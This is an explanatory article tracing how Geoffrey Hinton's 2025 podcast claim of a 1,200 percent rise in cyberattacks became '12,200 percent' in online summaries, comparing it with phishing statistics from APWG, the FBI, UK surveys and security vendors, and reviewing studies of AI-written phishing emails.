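# Hinton's claim that cyberattacks rose 12,200 percent between 2023 and 2024

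## What Hinton said, and how 1,200 became 12,200

In June 2025 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said on a podcast that cyberattacks had increased about twelvefold between 2023 and 2024. Two full transcripts of the episode give the increase as 1,200 percent, but several online summaries put it at 12,200 percent, and the claim has circulated in that form since.

Hinton is an emeritus professor of computer science at the University of Toronto and received the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, according to Kalvapalle's *Geoffrey Hinton discusses promise and perils of AI at Toronto Tech Week* (2025). He spent decades developing neural networks, the brain-inspired systems behind most current AI, and journalists often call him the "godfather of AI". He left Google in 2023 and has since devoted himself to warning the public about the technology. He regularly includes cybercrime in these warnings,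 and the University of Toronto's *What happens when AI is smarter than us?* (2026) quotes him naming it first among the bad things that people can do with AI.

The podcast, *The Diary of a CEO*, is a series of long interviews by the British entrepreneur Steven Bartlett. The episode with Hinton came out on 16 June 2025 and runs for an hour and a half.

A cyberattack is any attempt to break into, damage or misuse a computer system. Phishing is a kind of cyberattack that uses messages that appear to come from a trusted sender to obtain passwords, money or access. Attackers may gain that access through malicious software that the victim installs, a danger mentioned in the World Economic Forum's *Phishing attacks are up 1,200%. AI is both the cause and solution*. Hinton's number was for cyberattacks in general, but his explanation concerns phishing.

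### The passage in the episode

Early in the interview Hinton divided the risks of AI into two groups, those that come from people misusing it and those that come from AI becoming so intelligent that it no longer needs people. When Bartlett proposed going through the risks, Hinton started with misuse, and cyberattacks came first. Between 2023 and 2024, according to the transcript in The Singju Post's *Godfather of AI* (2025), they increased "by about a factor of 12, 1,200%". Hinton went on to say that this was "probably" because large language models make phishing much easier. (A large language model is an AI system trained on text that can write fluent messages, such as the models behind ChatGPT.)

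So Hinton hedged both the size of the rise and its cause. He named no source for the number, and Bartlett did not ask for one. Bartlett asked what a phishing attack is, and Hinton gave the example of a message from "your friend John", who is stuck in El Salvador and needs money. He added that the real aim of phishing attacks is to get the victim's login details, which security specialists call credential phishing.

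Bartlett and Hinton then discussed fraudulent advertisements that imitate Bartlett's voice, and Hinton described his own precautions. He has split his and his children's money between three Canadian banks, in case an attack brings one down, and he keeps a copy of his laptop's contents on a separate drive. He gave the figure in one sentence and did not return to it while they were discussing cyberattacks.

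A second full transcript, in Metacast's *Godfather of AI* (2025), has the same sentence with the same number. The two transcripts contain different mistakes, which suggests that neither site copied the other and gives their agreement more weight. Metacast has "Chuck GPT" for ChatGPT, "Jan Lacan" for the AI researcher Yann LeCun, and "Homeless" where Hinton evidently said "harm us". The Singju Post has all three right but contains other mistakes, such as "wipe it out" where Metacast has the more sensible "wipe us out". Errors like "Chuck GPT" are typical of speech recognition software, so at least one such program probably transcribed this passage from the recording and produced "12, 1,200%".

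The same words appear in Margaronis's December 2025 article, *AI PIONEER HINTON WARNS SUPER-INTELLIGENT AI THREATENS HUMAN EXISTENCE*, which cites the YouTube video of the interview. The article is weaker as a third source because Margaronis may have worked from The Singju Post's text, or from a source common to both. Margaronis ends one quotation at "because they can", the same odd place where The Singju Post breaks off Hinton's sentence and attributes the rest to Bartlett. In Metacast, the sentence continues. However, the wording of some other quotations differs between Margaronis and The Singju Post.

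### Factors and percentages

A factor is the final value divided by the starting value. A percentage increase is the change divided by the starting value, so converting a factor to a percentage increase means subtracting 1 and multiplying by 100.

If there were 100 attacks in 2023, a factor of 12 would mean 1,200 in 2024. That is 1,100 more attacks, an increase of 1,100 percent. An increase of 1,200 percent would mean 1,200 more attacks, or 1,300 in total, which is a factor of 13.

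| Expression | Factor | Percentage increase | Attacks in 2024 for every 100 in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a factor of 12" | 12 | 1,100% | 1,200 |
| "1,200%" | 13 | 1,200% | 1,300 |
| "12,200%" | 123 | 12,200% | 12,300 |

Taken literally, Hinton's two expressions therefore differ slightly. The gap between 12 and 13 is about 8 percent, which the word "about" easily covers. There is no gap if he meant that attacks in 2024 were at 1,200 percent of the 2023 level, a common loose usage. Journalists covering the subject make the same small slip. American Banker's *Fraudsters have a new use for generative AI* reports a "12-fold increase" for a finding by the security company SlashNext that Security Boulevard's *SlashNext* (2023) gives as a 1,265 percent increase, which is strictly a factor of 13.65.

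Even used loosely, "a factor of 12" can't mean a rise of 12,200 percent. If a company faced one attack a week in 2023, Hinton's "factor of 12" and "1,200%" would mean 12 or 13 a week in 2024. A 12,200 percent rise would mean 123 a week, about ten times as many. People ordinarily use "a factor of 12" and "1,200%" for the same increase, so Hinton's wording itself supports the transcripts, regardless of how carefully they were made.

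### The versions in circulation

Three summaries give the larger number. Video Highlight's *Godfather of AI*, a point-by-point digest of the YouTube video, puts the rise at "approximately 12,200%" and attributes it "largely" to language models. Thaki Cloud's blog post on the interview gives 12,200 percent twice, in the key messages at the top and under the heading on cyberattacks. The post drops the word "about" and presents the number as fact, with no sign that it is Hinton's estimate from an interview. The third summary is on a German web page, *zusammenfassung (Gemini 3) und full transcript*, whose title credits the summary to Google's AI model Gemini 3. It gives the increase as "12,200% recently", without naming the years being compared.

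None of the three is a news report. Two publications with their own editors give the smaller figure. SemiWiki, a website about the semiconductor industry, published *Godfather of AI* (2025) a month after the episode and put the rise at 1,200 percent. The Argentine newspaper El Cronista, writing in Spanish, put it at "more than" 1,200 percent.

El Cronista and SemiWiki reported the correct number but misstated other parts of the claim. El Cronista applied the figure to attacks "powered by AI", when Hinton had spoken of all cyberattacks. Attacks that use AI could multiply twelvefold from a very low starting point while the total hardly moved. The newspaper also presented the number as Hinton's own data, though he had offered no data. SemiWiki correctly referred to all cyberattacks, but it dropped Hinton's "probably" and stated as fact that the rise was due to phishing and the cloning of voices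 and images. Bartlett, not Hinton, brought up cloning, after Hinton had given his explanation.

The summaries that give 12,200 percent are unclear about the cause in much the same way. Thaki Cloud lists voice cloning under the figure. The German page adds AI's ability to find weaknesses in software, which Hinton discussed separately and mostly as a danger that would grow. Each summary combines things the two men said about cyberattacks over a couple of minutes and attaches them to the only number in the passage.

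*The Godfather of AI Sounds the Alarm*, an article on the recruitment website WhatJobs, gives yet another figure, smaller than Hinton's. It says that cyberattacks "surged by 200% in just one year", which would be a factor of 3. It adds that nation-states increasingly organise such attacks, which Hinton does not say in this part of the interview. The figure reappears further down as "over 200%" in an advertisement for the site's own cybersecurity job listings.

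### Where the extra digit probably came from

The most likely explanation is that an automatic transcript ran together "12" and "1,200%", which Hinton said one directly after the other. This is an inference, but it fits the sound of the words well, at least if he pronounced the second number "one thousand two hundred". Without the short pause and the word "one", "twelve, one thousand two hundred percent" becomes "twelve thousand two hundred percent". The slip is a little harder to explain if he said "twelve hundred", and the transcripts use digits, so they do not show which he said.

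Other details also suggest that speech-recognition software made the error. Video Highlight spells Hinton's first name "Jeffrey" and has "Replet" for Replit, a tool for building software. Such mistakes are common in automatic transcription and unlikely from a person who knew the names. The spelling "Jeffrey" is weak evidence by itself, since Metacast also uses it but has the right number. Stronger evidence is that all three summaries with 12,200 percent are connected to the video. Video Highlight covers it under a title slightly different from the audio episode's, the German page gives times in the video for each point, and Thaki Cloud invites its readers to watch it. If all three drew on the same automatic captions, one error in those captions would explain why the same wrong number appears in texts that otherwise share little wording. Copying from one summary to the next would also explain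 it.

The 200 percent in the WhatJobs article may have the same origin. "12,200%" and "12, 200%" differ by a single space, and a reader who saw the second could easily take "200%" for the whole figure. The article also spells Hinton's first name "Jeffrey". This explanation is more speculative than the one for the 12,200 percent figure.

The speech recognition may instead have worked perfectly. "12, 1,200%" is awkward to read, and a person or a language model summarising a correct transcript could have merged the two numbers. The captions on the YouTube video would help to decide between the two explanations. If they have 12,200, the error arose in the transcription, and if they have 12 and 1,200, it arose later.

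The recording is better evidence of what Hinton said than any transcript or summary. The German page places the remark at 12:11 in the video, and the chapter list in Metacast's episode description starts the cyberattack section at 12:29 in the audio version. Until someone checks the recording, the case for 1,200 rests on two transcripts that seem to be independent and on the sense of the sentence. The figure also fits Hinton's earlier public statements, since in May 2024 he had already cited a 1,200 percent rise in phishing.

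Web searches for the 12,200 percent figure return no correction by Hinton, the podcast or a fact-checking organisation. This is only weak evidence that none exists, since such searches could easily miss a short note under a video or a social media post. If the transcripts are right, Hinton had little to correct, because the people who summarised him made the error.

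## Where the 1,200 percent figure came from

Hinton had used the 1,200 percent figure just over a year before the podcast, when he attributed it to Dawn Song, a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, who works on computer security. On 31 May 2024, the journalist Nicholas Thompson interviewed him by video link at AI for Good, a United Nations summit in Geneva, and asked about his fears for the next twelve months. Hinton started with "something I know very little about, which is cybercrime". He said he had recently heard Song speak, and "she said that phishing attacks went up 1200% last year".

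According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Geoffrey Hinton (remote) and Nicholas Thompson (in-person)* (2024), Hinton added that phishing messages were getting much better. Chatbots now wrote many of them, so spelling mistakes and odd syntax no longer gave them away. He then repeated that he didn't know much about the subject.

Software made this transcript, and it contains errors such as "Turin Prize" for the Turing Prize, so the number could in principle be a mishearing too. Hinton wrote "Phishing attacks increased 1200% last year" in his slides for the Global HR Forum in Seoul, *What Must Humans Focus on in the Era of AI Transformation (AX)*. The forum took place on 30 and 31 October 2024, according to another speaker's slides, Andersen's *AI Robotics and the Revitalization of HR* (2024). Hinton's slides are the best evidence that he meant 1,200 percent and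 not 12,200, because they did not pass through speech recognition.

Hinton repeated it in Stockholm on 6 December 2024, in the interview published as the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*. The table compares the four occasions.

| Date | Occasion | What rose | Period | Source named | Cause of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 May 2024 | AI for Good | Phishing attacks | "last year" | Dawn Song | None stated |
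| October 2024 | Global HR Forum slides | Phishing attacks | "last year" | None | Chatbots, by implication |
| 6 December 2024 | Nobel interview | Phishing attacks | "last year" | None | "Probably largely" language models |
| June 2025 | *The Diary of a CEO* | Cyberattacks | "between 2023 and 2024" | None | "Probably" language models |

Hinton first dropped Song's name and the warning about his own ignorance. By December he was also attributing the growth in phishing to chatbots. In May he had said only that phishing was growing and that chatbots were making it more convincing.

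The change from phishing to cyberattacks came last, and the Nobel interview suggests how it happened. In that interview, Hinton introduced cyberattacks as a risk, explained that criminals were so far using AI mainly for better phishing, and then gave the figure for phishing. On the podcast he went straight from the risk to the number, so he made a much broader claim about cyberattacks, though he probably still meant phishing. Criminals can send thirteen times as many phishing emails without breaking into thirteen times as many computers, because filters stop many of the messages and most recipients ignore the rest.

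The new dates may have a similarly simple origin. In 2024, "last year" meant 2023, but anyone who remembered the phrase in 2025 would take it to mean 2024. This is a guess, but it would explain why the period moved by a year while the number stayed the same. That would be a strange coincidence if Hinton had found new data.

Hinton no longer gave a source for the statistic, but he still deferred to specialists on another point. A little later in the podcast, according to The Singju Post, he said that "some people who know a lot" believe AI may be inventing new kinds of cyberattack by 2030.

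### Dawn Song's part

Hinton did not say which of Song's talks he had heard. *Impact of Frontier AI in the Landscape of Cyber Security*, Song's five-minute version of an hour-long talk, does not include the figure. Song told that audience that AI already helped attackers to some extent, "especially for social engineering" (manipulating people instead of machines), but that its abilities were still limited for attacks on machines.

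The short talk ends with an invitation to read a draft paper, probably *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025), which Song co-wrote and which appeared in April 2025. The paper collects evidence on how attackers and defenders use AI. In its discussion of attacks on people, it cites a 135 percent increase in social engineering attacks after ChatGPT came into wide use in 2023, and a 260 percent increase in voice phishing (phishing by phone) between 2022 and 2023. Those are increases by factors of 2.35 and 3.6, while Hinton's number corresponds to a factor of 12 or 13.

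Two months before the podcast, Song, the researcher Hinton had credited, put her name to the much smaller increases in the paper. This does not show that Hinton misremembered. Song may well have had 1,200 percent on a slide in the spring of 2024 and preferred other studies a year later, and the three numbers measure different things.

Guo and colleagues also found that, as of early 2025, most AI-driven attacks on software existed only in research, while AI-driven attacks on people were already happening on a large scale. The podcast version loses this distinction. Phishing targets people, so a figure for phishing can't represent both kinds of attack.

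### The most likely original

Song works in universities and would probably have taken such a number from somebody else's data. The best candidate is the 1,265 percent increase in phishing emails that the security company SlashNext announced on 30 October 2023. It concerns phishing, as Hinton's figure did until 2025, and the data end in September 2023, which a speaker in May 2024 would call "last year". The size is also close, but 1,265 rounds to 1,300, so if this is the source, somebody must have cut off the last two digits or dropped the "more than" from "more than 1,200 percent".

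The link is based on this match of subject, size and date. Hinton did not mention SlashNext on any of the four occasions, and web searches found no slide or paper by Song that cites the company for the figure.

Other organisations were using similar numbers. The World Economic Forum has a short video about phishing with "up 1,200%" in its title. Its description gives a future cost of cybercrime "by 2025", so the video probably predates that year. The figure may be another rounded version of SlashNext's result, and Song could have taken it from the video, but nothing shows that she did. In June 2024 Fortune (2024) reported that the consulting firm Accenture had seen a 1,000 percent increase in phishing over the past twelve months. Accenture's statement came almost a month after Hinton's interview, so it cannot be the source, but it does show that people in the industry were citing increases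 of about this size. The number may therefore have reached Song by some other route.

### What SlashNext counted

In the press release for its *State of Phishing Report*, SlashNext (2023) says that its researchers analysed "billions of threats" in email, on mobile phones and in web browsers from the fourth quarter of 2022 to the third quarter of 2023. Malicious phishing emails rose by 1,265 percent in that time and credential phishing by 967 percent.

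The company also surveyed more than 300 cybersecurity professionals. According to SiliconANGLE's *SlashNext report uncovers 1,265% increase in phishing emails in a year* (2023), 77 percent said they had been targets of phishing, and close to half had received a business email compromise attack, in which the attacker poses as a colleague, executive or supplier to commit fraud. Those answers show how common phishing was but not how fast it was growing, so the 1,265 percent must come from messages that SlashNext's own systems flagged. It therefore measures the increase in attacks that one company's products caught, presumably mostly among its own customers.

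The starting period for the comparison is the last quarter of 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, so two of that quarter's three months came before it. SlashNext's headline dates the rise from ChatGPT's launch, which roughly fits. But "an increase in the 12 months" could mean that the company compared the first and last quarters, or the first and last months. A comparison of single months would be more sensitive to one large wave of emails.

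SlashNext also reported an average of 31,000 phishing attacks a day. Osterman Research's *Some thoughts on SlashNext's 2023 report on phishing* (2023) objected that the company had not disclosed how many emails it examined to find them. SlashNext saw an unknown share of the roughly 350 billion emails sent worldwide each day. If it examined 10 million a day, about one in 320 was phishing, but if it examined a billion, only about one in 32,000 was. Without the total, nobody outside the company can tell whether phishing became more common or SlashNext examined more emails.

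The daily average allows an estimate of the baseline. If the 1,265 percent compares the first quarter with the last, and the count grew by the same factor each quarter, an average of 31,000 a day means about 5,500 a day in the first quarter and 74,000 in the last. For a count of attacks on companies in many countries, 5,500 a day is a small base, and a few large new customers could have raised it noticeably.

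It is also unclear what SlashNext meant by a threat. An average of 31,000 attacks a day comes to about 11 million a year, far short of "billions of threats". The larger number must include much more than phishing attacks, perhaps every suspicious link or message that the software checked.

SlashNext sells protection against phishing, and alarming statistics help it find customers. This incentive doesn't make the count false, but it affects which results reach the public. The company chose the period and the categories. It reported two large increases, put the larger one in the headline and linked it to ChatGPT.

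### How a detection count can outgrow the attacks

A detection count depends on how many attacks each customer receives, how many customers the company has, how much of their traffic its software checks and how much of the phishing in that traffic the software detects. These quantities multiply, so several moderate increases can together produce an enormous one. The numbers in the next table are invented and do not describe SlashNext.

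| Invented example | First quarter | Last quarter | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mailboxes protected | 100,000 | 300,000 | 3 |
| Phishing messages per mailbox | 10 | 15 | 1.5 |
| Share of these that the software checks | 50% | 80% | 1.6 |
| Share of checked phishing that it recognises | 50% | 90% | 1.8 |
| **Phishing messages detected** | **250,000** | **3,240,000** | **12.96** |

The company in this example could truthfully announce that its phishing detections had risen by almost 1,200 percent, even though the average mailbox would have received 15 phishing messages in the quarter instead of 10, an increase of 50 percent.

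All of these changes are plausible for a growing security company. According to SiliconANGLE, business email compromise made up 68 percent of the phishing emails in SlashNext's report. Those messages contained only text, so software that looks for dangerous links and attachments has trouble catching them. If a company updates its software halfway through the year to recognise them, its count jumps even if criminals send no more of them than before.

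Reporting detections per mailbox, or per million emails examined, would correct for all this if the customers and detection rules stayed the same throughout the period. SlashNext did not report its headline figures this way. A company can also report too small a rise if it loses customers or its software misses a new kind of attack.

There are still good reasons to take the data seriously. They record messages that SlashNext's systems caught, which makes them better evidence than impressions or survey answers. A factor of 13.65 is also hard to explain by customer growth and better software alone. If SlashNext had tripled its customer base within the year and attacks per mailbox had not risen, it would have had to catch about 4.5 times as large a share of attacks at the end as at the start. That is impossible if it was already catching more than 22 percent, because the share cannot exceed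 100 percent. Unless the company grew extremely fast or started with very poor detection, its customers did receive more phishing, but the published numbers don't show how much more.

### SlashNext's later figures

SlashNext reported further increases after October 2023, and one of them might fit Hinton's dates better. In May 2024 the company published figures for the previous six months, the previous twelve months and the whole period since ChatGPT's launch. The figure since launch was the largest, and Adaptive Security's *4151% increase in phishing since the launch of ChatGPT* (2024), a blog post by another security company, has it in the title. SlashNext reported on the second half of 2024 at the end of that year.

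| SlashNext report | Period | Increase | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Fourth quarter of 2022 to third quarter of 2023 | 1,265% | 13.7 |
| May 2024 | Previous six months | 341% | 4.4 |
| May 2024 | Previous twelve months | 856% | 9.6 |
| May 2024 | Since ChatGPT's launch | 4,151% | 42.5 |
| Late 2024 | Second half of 2024 | 202% | 3.0 |

None of them matches "a factor of 12" between 2023 and 2024. The 856 percent increase covers the right period, roughly from spring 2023 to spring 2024, but it is a factor of less than 10, and Hinton was already using 1,200 percent that May. The 1,265 percent increase is about the right size, but its data end before 2024. SlashNext reported a 703 percent increase in credential phishing in late 2024, which is a factor of 8 and also too small.

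The figures are too inconsistent to calculate a value for the missing period. If phishing was at 42.5 times its starting level in spring 2024 and had grown by a factor of 4.4 in six months, it would have been at about 9.6 times that level in autumn 2023. But the October 2023 report gave a figure of 13.7 times. SlashNext may have counted different kinds of attack in the two reports, which would explain the difference.

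Multiplying the increases also gives a result that is hard to believe. A factor of 42.5 by spring 2024 and another factor of 3 in the second half of the year would put phishing at more than 120 times its late-2022 level, even with no growth in between. Someone who received one phishing message a week before ChatGPT would have been receiving about 18 a day two years later. Part of the growth much more likely came from changes in SlashNext's customer base and software.

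## What other counts show for 2023 and 2024

None of the main public counts shows a rise in cyberattacks close to twelvefold between 2023 and 2024, and several fell. The security company Check Point reported one of the larger increases in the number of attacks, 44 percent. The steepest rise in the figures below is in the money that victims told the FBI they had lost to phishing, which grew by 274 percent, to 3.7 times the 2023 amount.

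Nobody counts every cyberattack in the world, and the organisations that count some of them use different units. Companies that run email filters count the phishing emails they detect, including attempts they block. Other organisations count phishing sites, and thousands of emails may link to the same fake login page. Some count complaints, which recipients may file if they lose money. Others count breaches, such as when an attacker uses a stolen password to enter an employer's network.

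Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026) describes an automated business email compromise campaign that reached more than 67,000 users at 42,000 organisations in under three hours. It could be counted as one attack, 42,000 attacks or more than 67,000, depending on whether the unit is the campaign, the organisation or the user.

Counts of different things can also move in opposite directions. Microsoft detected about 7.6 billion phishing emails in the second quarter of 2026, and the monthly number fell by 11 percent, from 2.7 billion in April to 2.4 billion in June, according to KnowBe4's *Microsoft Observed 7.6 Billion Phishing Emails in Q2 2026* (2026). Over the same months, the number of phishing sites recorded by the Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry association, rose by 31 percent, from 325,934 to 425,808, according to APWG's *Phishing Activity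 Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026).

### Phishing sites

APWG publishes totals every quarter, so its data cover all of 2023 and 2024. Its members and the public send in phishing emails and links, and APWG counts the distinct websites behind them. Thousands of customised links to one fake page count as a single attack.

APWG counted 4,987,809 phishing attacks in 2023 and called it the worst year on record (*Phishing Activity Trends Report, 4th Quarter 2023*, 2024). Its *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 4th Quarter 2025* (2026) puts the total for 2024 at 3.76 million, a fall of 25 percent. A twelvefold rise would have meant about 60 million attacks in 2024, and a 12,200 percent rise more than 600 million.

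Even the highest quarter of 2024 had fewer phishing attacks (989,123) than the lowest quarter of 2023 (999,956), according to APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 1st Quarter 2025*.

Part of the fall happened because the company Freenom stopped giving away web addresses in January 2023. Phishers had used those addresses for 14 percent of attacks worldwide, and they ran out of free ones in the middle of that year. But even if 14 percent of all the attacks in 2023 had depended on Freenom, removing them from APWG's count would still leave the 2024 total about 12 percent lower than the 2023 total.

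The more serious weakness is that APWG's main count misses fraud that doesn't use a website. Text-only messages made up most of the phishing emails SlashNext counted in 2023, and they could surge without changing the number of phishing sites. APWG also counts distinct email subject lines, which may capture some of these messages. It has called this count a rough proxy for the amount of phishing. The count rose 28 percent, from 68,013 in the last quarter of 2023 to 87,125 in the first quarter of 2025.

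Phishing sites have since become slightly more common. APWG recorded 3.8 million in 2025 and just over 2 million in the first half of 2026. At that pace, the 2026 total would be about 4.1 million, still fewer than in 2023.

Another series has grown faster. The Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Activity* gives 846,385 phishing reports for August to October 2024. The center collected 2,198,814 for May to July 2026, 2.6 times as many. However, several reports can concern the same attack, and these figures start too late to test a claim about 2023. Both series also stop before the AI-assisted attacks of autumn 2026.

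### Complaints and losses in the United States

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects complaints from victims of online crime, mostly in the United States. Complaints about phishing and spoofing (faking the sender of a message) fell 35 percent, from 298,878 in 2023 to 193,407 in 2024, according to the FBI's *2024 IC3 Annual Report*. A 12,200 percent rise would have brought the 2024 count to almost 37 million, about one complaint for every nine people in the United States.

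The FBI gives each complaint only one crime type, so some of the fall could come from how it classified complaints. For example, a phishing email that leads to a fraudulent company payment may appear under business email compromise. But complaints about business email compromise hardly changed, going from 21,489 in 2023 to 21,442 in 2024. None of the 26 crime types in the report doubled. Complaints about crimes against children grew most, by 89 percent, followed by extortion at 79 percent.

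The total number of complaints doesn't depend on how they are sorted. The FBI received about 880,000 complaints in 2023, according to Axios' *Scammers stole $16.6 billion from victims last year* (2025), and 859,532 in 2024.

Reported losses from all online crime rose 33 percent, from $12.5 billion in 2023 to $16.6 billion in 2024, although the number of complaints fell slightly. The average loss per complaint therefore grew by about 36 percent. The US Federal Trade Commission, which collects fraud reports separately, received roughly the same number in both years, according to Military Consumer, a US government website. The losses in those reports rose by $2.5 billion, to $12.5 billion. One in three people who reported fraud in 2024 had lost money, up from one in four in 2023.

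Reported losses from phishing rose from $18.7 million in 2023 to $70.0 million in 2024, the 274 percent increase mentioned above. This is the figure in the FBI's data most favorable to Hinton's claim, but it is erratic. Phishing losses had fallen 88 percent from $160.0 million in 2022, and in 2024 they were still less than half the 2022 total. A few large cases can considerably change a sum this small.

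According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), total complaints rose by 17 percent to 1,008,597 in 2025, and losses rose by 26 percent to $20.9 billion. Phishing losses tripled to $215.8 million, but phishing complaints fell slightly to 191,561.

### What British businesses noticed

Each year the British government asks a random sample of about 2,000 businesses whether they have identified a cyber breach or attack in the past twelve months. The interviews for the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025* (2025), by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and the Home Office, took place between August and December 2024. The answers therefore mostly concern late 2023 to late 2024, and those in the previous edition concern the year before.

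The share of businesses with any breach or attack fell from 50 to 43 percent between the two editions, and the share with a phishing attack fell from 42 to 37 percent. Small firms account for most of the change. Among large businesses, the overall share fell only from 75 to 74 percent.

DSIT and the Home Office changed the wording of the main question for the 2024 edition, so its results can't be compared with those from earlier editions. Both editions compared here used the new wording, so the change doesn't affect this comparison.

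The share of businesses that notice phishing is still a poor test of a twelvefold rise. If the share is 42 percent one year, it can grow by at most a factor of 2.4 the next, to 100 percent, however many more messages arrive. How often businesses notice attacks is a more useful measure. In the 2025 edition, 52 percent of the affected businesses noticed an attack at least once a month and 29 percent at least once a week, both in line with the previous year. If attacks had multiplied by twelve, a business that used to notice one a month would have noticed almost three a week, so the weekly share would have risen to more than half.

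Only 16 percent of the businesses affected by these attacks reported a negative outcome, such as stolen money or lost access to files, so even a correct count of attacks would be a poor measure of how many succeeded.

DSIT and the Home Office's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) again found that 43 percent of businesses had experienced a breach or attack. It found that 38 percent had experienced phishing.

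### Attempts counted by companies

The British internet provider Beaming counts attempted cyberattacks, including those that businesses don't notice. It reported 753,341 per UK business in 2024, which is one every 42 seconds and 4 percent more than in 2023. The number for 2023 was therefore about 724,000.

If attempts per business had risen by 12,200 percent to reach 753,341, there would have been only about 6,100 in 2023, or 17 a day. Beaming's figure for that year is almost 120 times as high. A 1,200 percent rise would imply about 58,000 attempts in 2023, less than a twelfth of Beaming's figure. At this scale, almost all attempts are presumably automated rather than the work of a person choosing a target, so the count is a weak guide to serious attacks.

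Check Point reports that its customers worldwide faced an average of 1,158 attacks per organisation per week in 2023 and 1,673 in 2024, an increase of 44 percent. Because these are averages per organisation, a growing number of customers alone can't explain the increase.

The table puts the series together. The UK survey's years run roughly from autumn to autumn.

| Who counts | What is counted | 2023 | 2024 | Change | Main weakness |
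|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APWG | Phishing sites | 4,987,809 | 3.76 million | −25% | Misses fraud without a website |
| FBI | Phishing and spoofing complaints | 298,878 | 193,407 | −35% | Many victims never complain |
| FBI | All complaints | About 880,000 | 859,532 | −2% | Includes fraud that involves no hacking |
| FBI | Phishing losses | $18.7 million | $70.0 million | +274% | Erratic from year to year |
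| FBI | All losses | $12.5 billion | $16.6 billion | +33% | Measures money, not attacks |
| DSIT and Home Office | UK businesses with any breach or attack | 50% | 43% | −14% | Misses attacks that nobody noticed |
| DSIT and Home Office | UK businesses with a phishing attack | 42% | 37% | −12% | Cannot exceed 100% |
| Check Point | Weekly attacks per organisation | 1,158 | 1,673 | +44% | One company's customers |
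| Beaming | Attempts per UK business | About 724,000 | 753,341 | +4% | Mostly automated attempts |

### How far apart security companies were for the year before

Hinton's number probably describes an earlier period, from late 2022 to late 2023, so it should be compared with other counts from that time, which vary widely.

| Who counts | Period | What is counted | Increase | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
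| APWG | 2022 to 2023 | Phishing sites | 6% | 1.1 |
| Zscaler | 2022 to 2023 | Phishing attempts in its customers' web traffic | 58.2% | 1.6 |
| Acronis | Second half of 2022 to second half of 2023 | Email attacks on its customers | 222% | 3.2 |
| OpSec Security | Fourth quarter of 2022 to fourth quarter of 2023 | Voice phishing | Nearly 260% | 3.6 |
| SlashNext | Fourth quarter of 2022 to third quarter of 2023 | Phishing emails | 1,265% | 13.7 |

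SlashNext, Zscaler, Acronis and OpSec Security all sell protection, and all reported an increase. But SlashNext's factor is almost four times the next largest and more than eight times Zscaler's. The different periods and units explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it, since phishing emails and phishing sites are often parts of the same attack.

The OpSec figure appears in APWG's report for the last quarter of 2023 and is probably the source of the 260 percent rise in voice phishing that Song and her co-authors cited in 2025.

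APWG's quarterly data fit SlashNext's result especially badly. APWG counted a record 1,624,144 phishing sites in the first quarter of 2023 but 38 percent fewer in the third, when SlashNext's period ended. Both counts could be right if criminals sent far more emails per site, or if most of the growth was in messages without links. Otherwise, SlashNext's count mainly reflects its own customers and software.

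### Could unreported attacks hide the rise?

Official figures miss much online crime. The FBI's totals include only victims who file a report, according to The American Bazaar. The Consumer Federation of America estimates that Americans lost $148.2 billion to online crime in 2025, over seven times what they reported to the FBI, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026).

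But under-reporting lowers the count in both years. If one victim in ten complains each year, complaints still rise by the same percentage as attacks. Under-reporting could hide a rise only if the share of victims who complain fell almost as steeply as attacks increased.

Phishing complaints in 2024 were at 65 percent of their 2023 level. If the number of victims had grown by a factor of 12, the share who complained would have had to fall to about 5.4 percent of what it was (65 percent divided by 12). For example, if one victim in ten complained in 2023, only one in 185 would have complained in 2024. If the number of victims had risen by 12,200 percent, only one in 1,900 would have.

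Nothing suggests such a collapse. Total complaints barely changed and extortion complaints rose by 79 percent, so for it to have happened, phishing victims would have had to stop filing complaints while victims of other crimes kept filing them.

Reporting can change fast. Some email systems stop users from forwarding phishing messages to APWG because the messages look harmful. The number of campaigns reported to APWG fell from 81,710 in the third quarter of 2025 to 35,583 in the first quarter of 2026, then recovered to 83,951 in the second quarter. Even if blocked reports caused that whole swing, it is only a factor of about 2.4. Reporting to the FBI would have had to fall by a factor of about 18 to hide a twelvefold rise in attacks.

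The British survey avoids much of the problem because interviewers ask businesses directly. In the latest edition, only 40 percent of affected businesses had reported their most disruptive breach to anyone outside the business, but the survey also includes the other 60 percent. DSIT and the Home Office warn that its results may still be too low, because businesses may not notice an attack or may not want to mention it.

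If filters improved, a rise in phishing emails could fail to show up in complaints and surveys. For example, if filters had let through 5 percent of these emails in 2023 and 0.4 percent in 2024, criminals could have sent twelve times as many without more reaching anyone. Check Point and Beaming count attempts that their systems stopped, and those rose by 44 and 4 percent respectively, but neither figure is for email alone.

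## Whether AI caused the rise

Hinton told Bartlett that large language models were "probably" behind the increase. Experiments show that AI can write effective phishing messages. But AI could have caused a twelvefold rise only if criminals were using it for almost all their phishing by 2024 and would not have sent most of those messages without it. In most measurements of real attacks, AI's share is far lower.

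### How well AI writes phishing

*AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams* (Heiding, Schneier and Vishwanath, 2024) describes an experiment in which 112 people received phishing emails. When OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote the email, 37 percent of recipients clicked on the link. The click rate was 74 percent for emails written by human experts who followed a set of psychological guidelines, and 62 percent for emails that GPT-4 drafted and experts corrected.

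A newer model did better in *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing*, a study by Heiding, Lermen and colleagues of phishing tailored to one recipient. The researchers divided 101 people into four groups. For two groups, an AI tool looked up each person online and had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet write a personal email. When the tool worked alone, 54 percent clicked, and when people could correct its work, 56 percent did. In the other two groups, 54 percent clicked on an email written by human experts and 12 percent clicked on ordinary spam.

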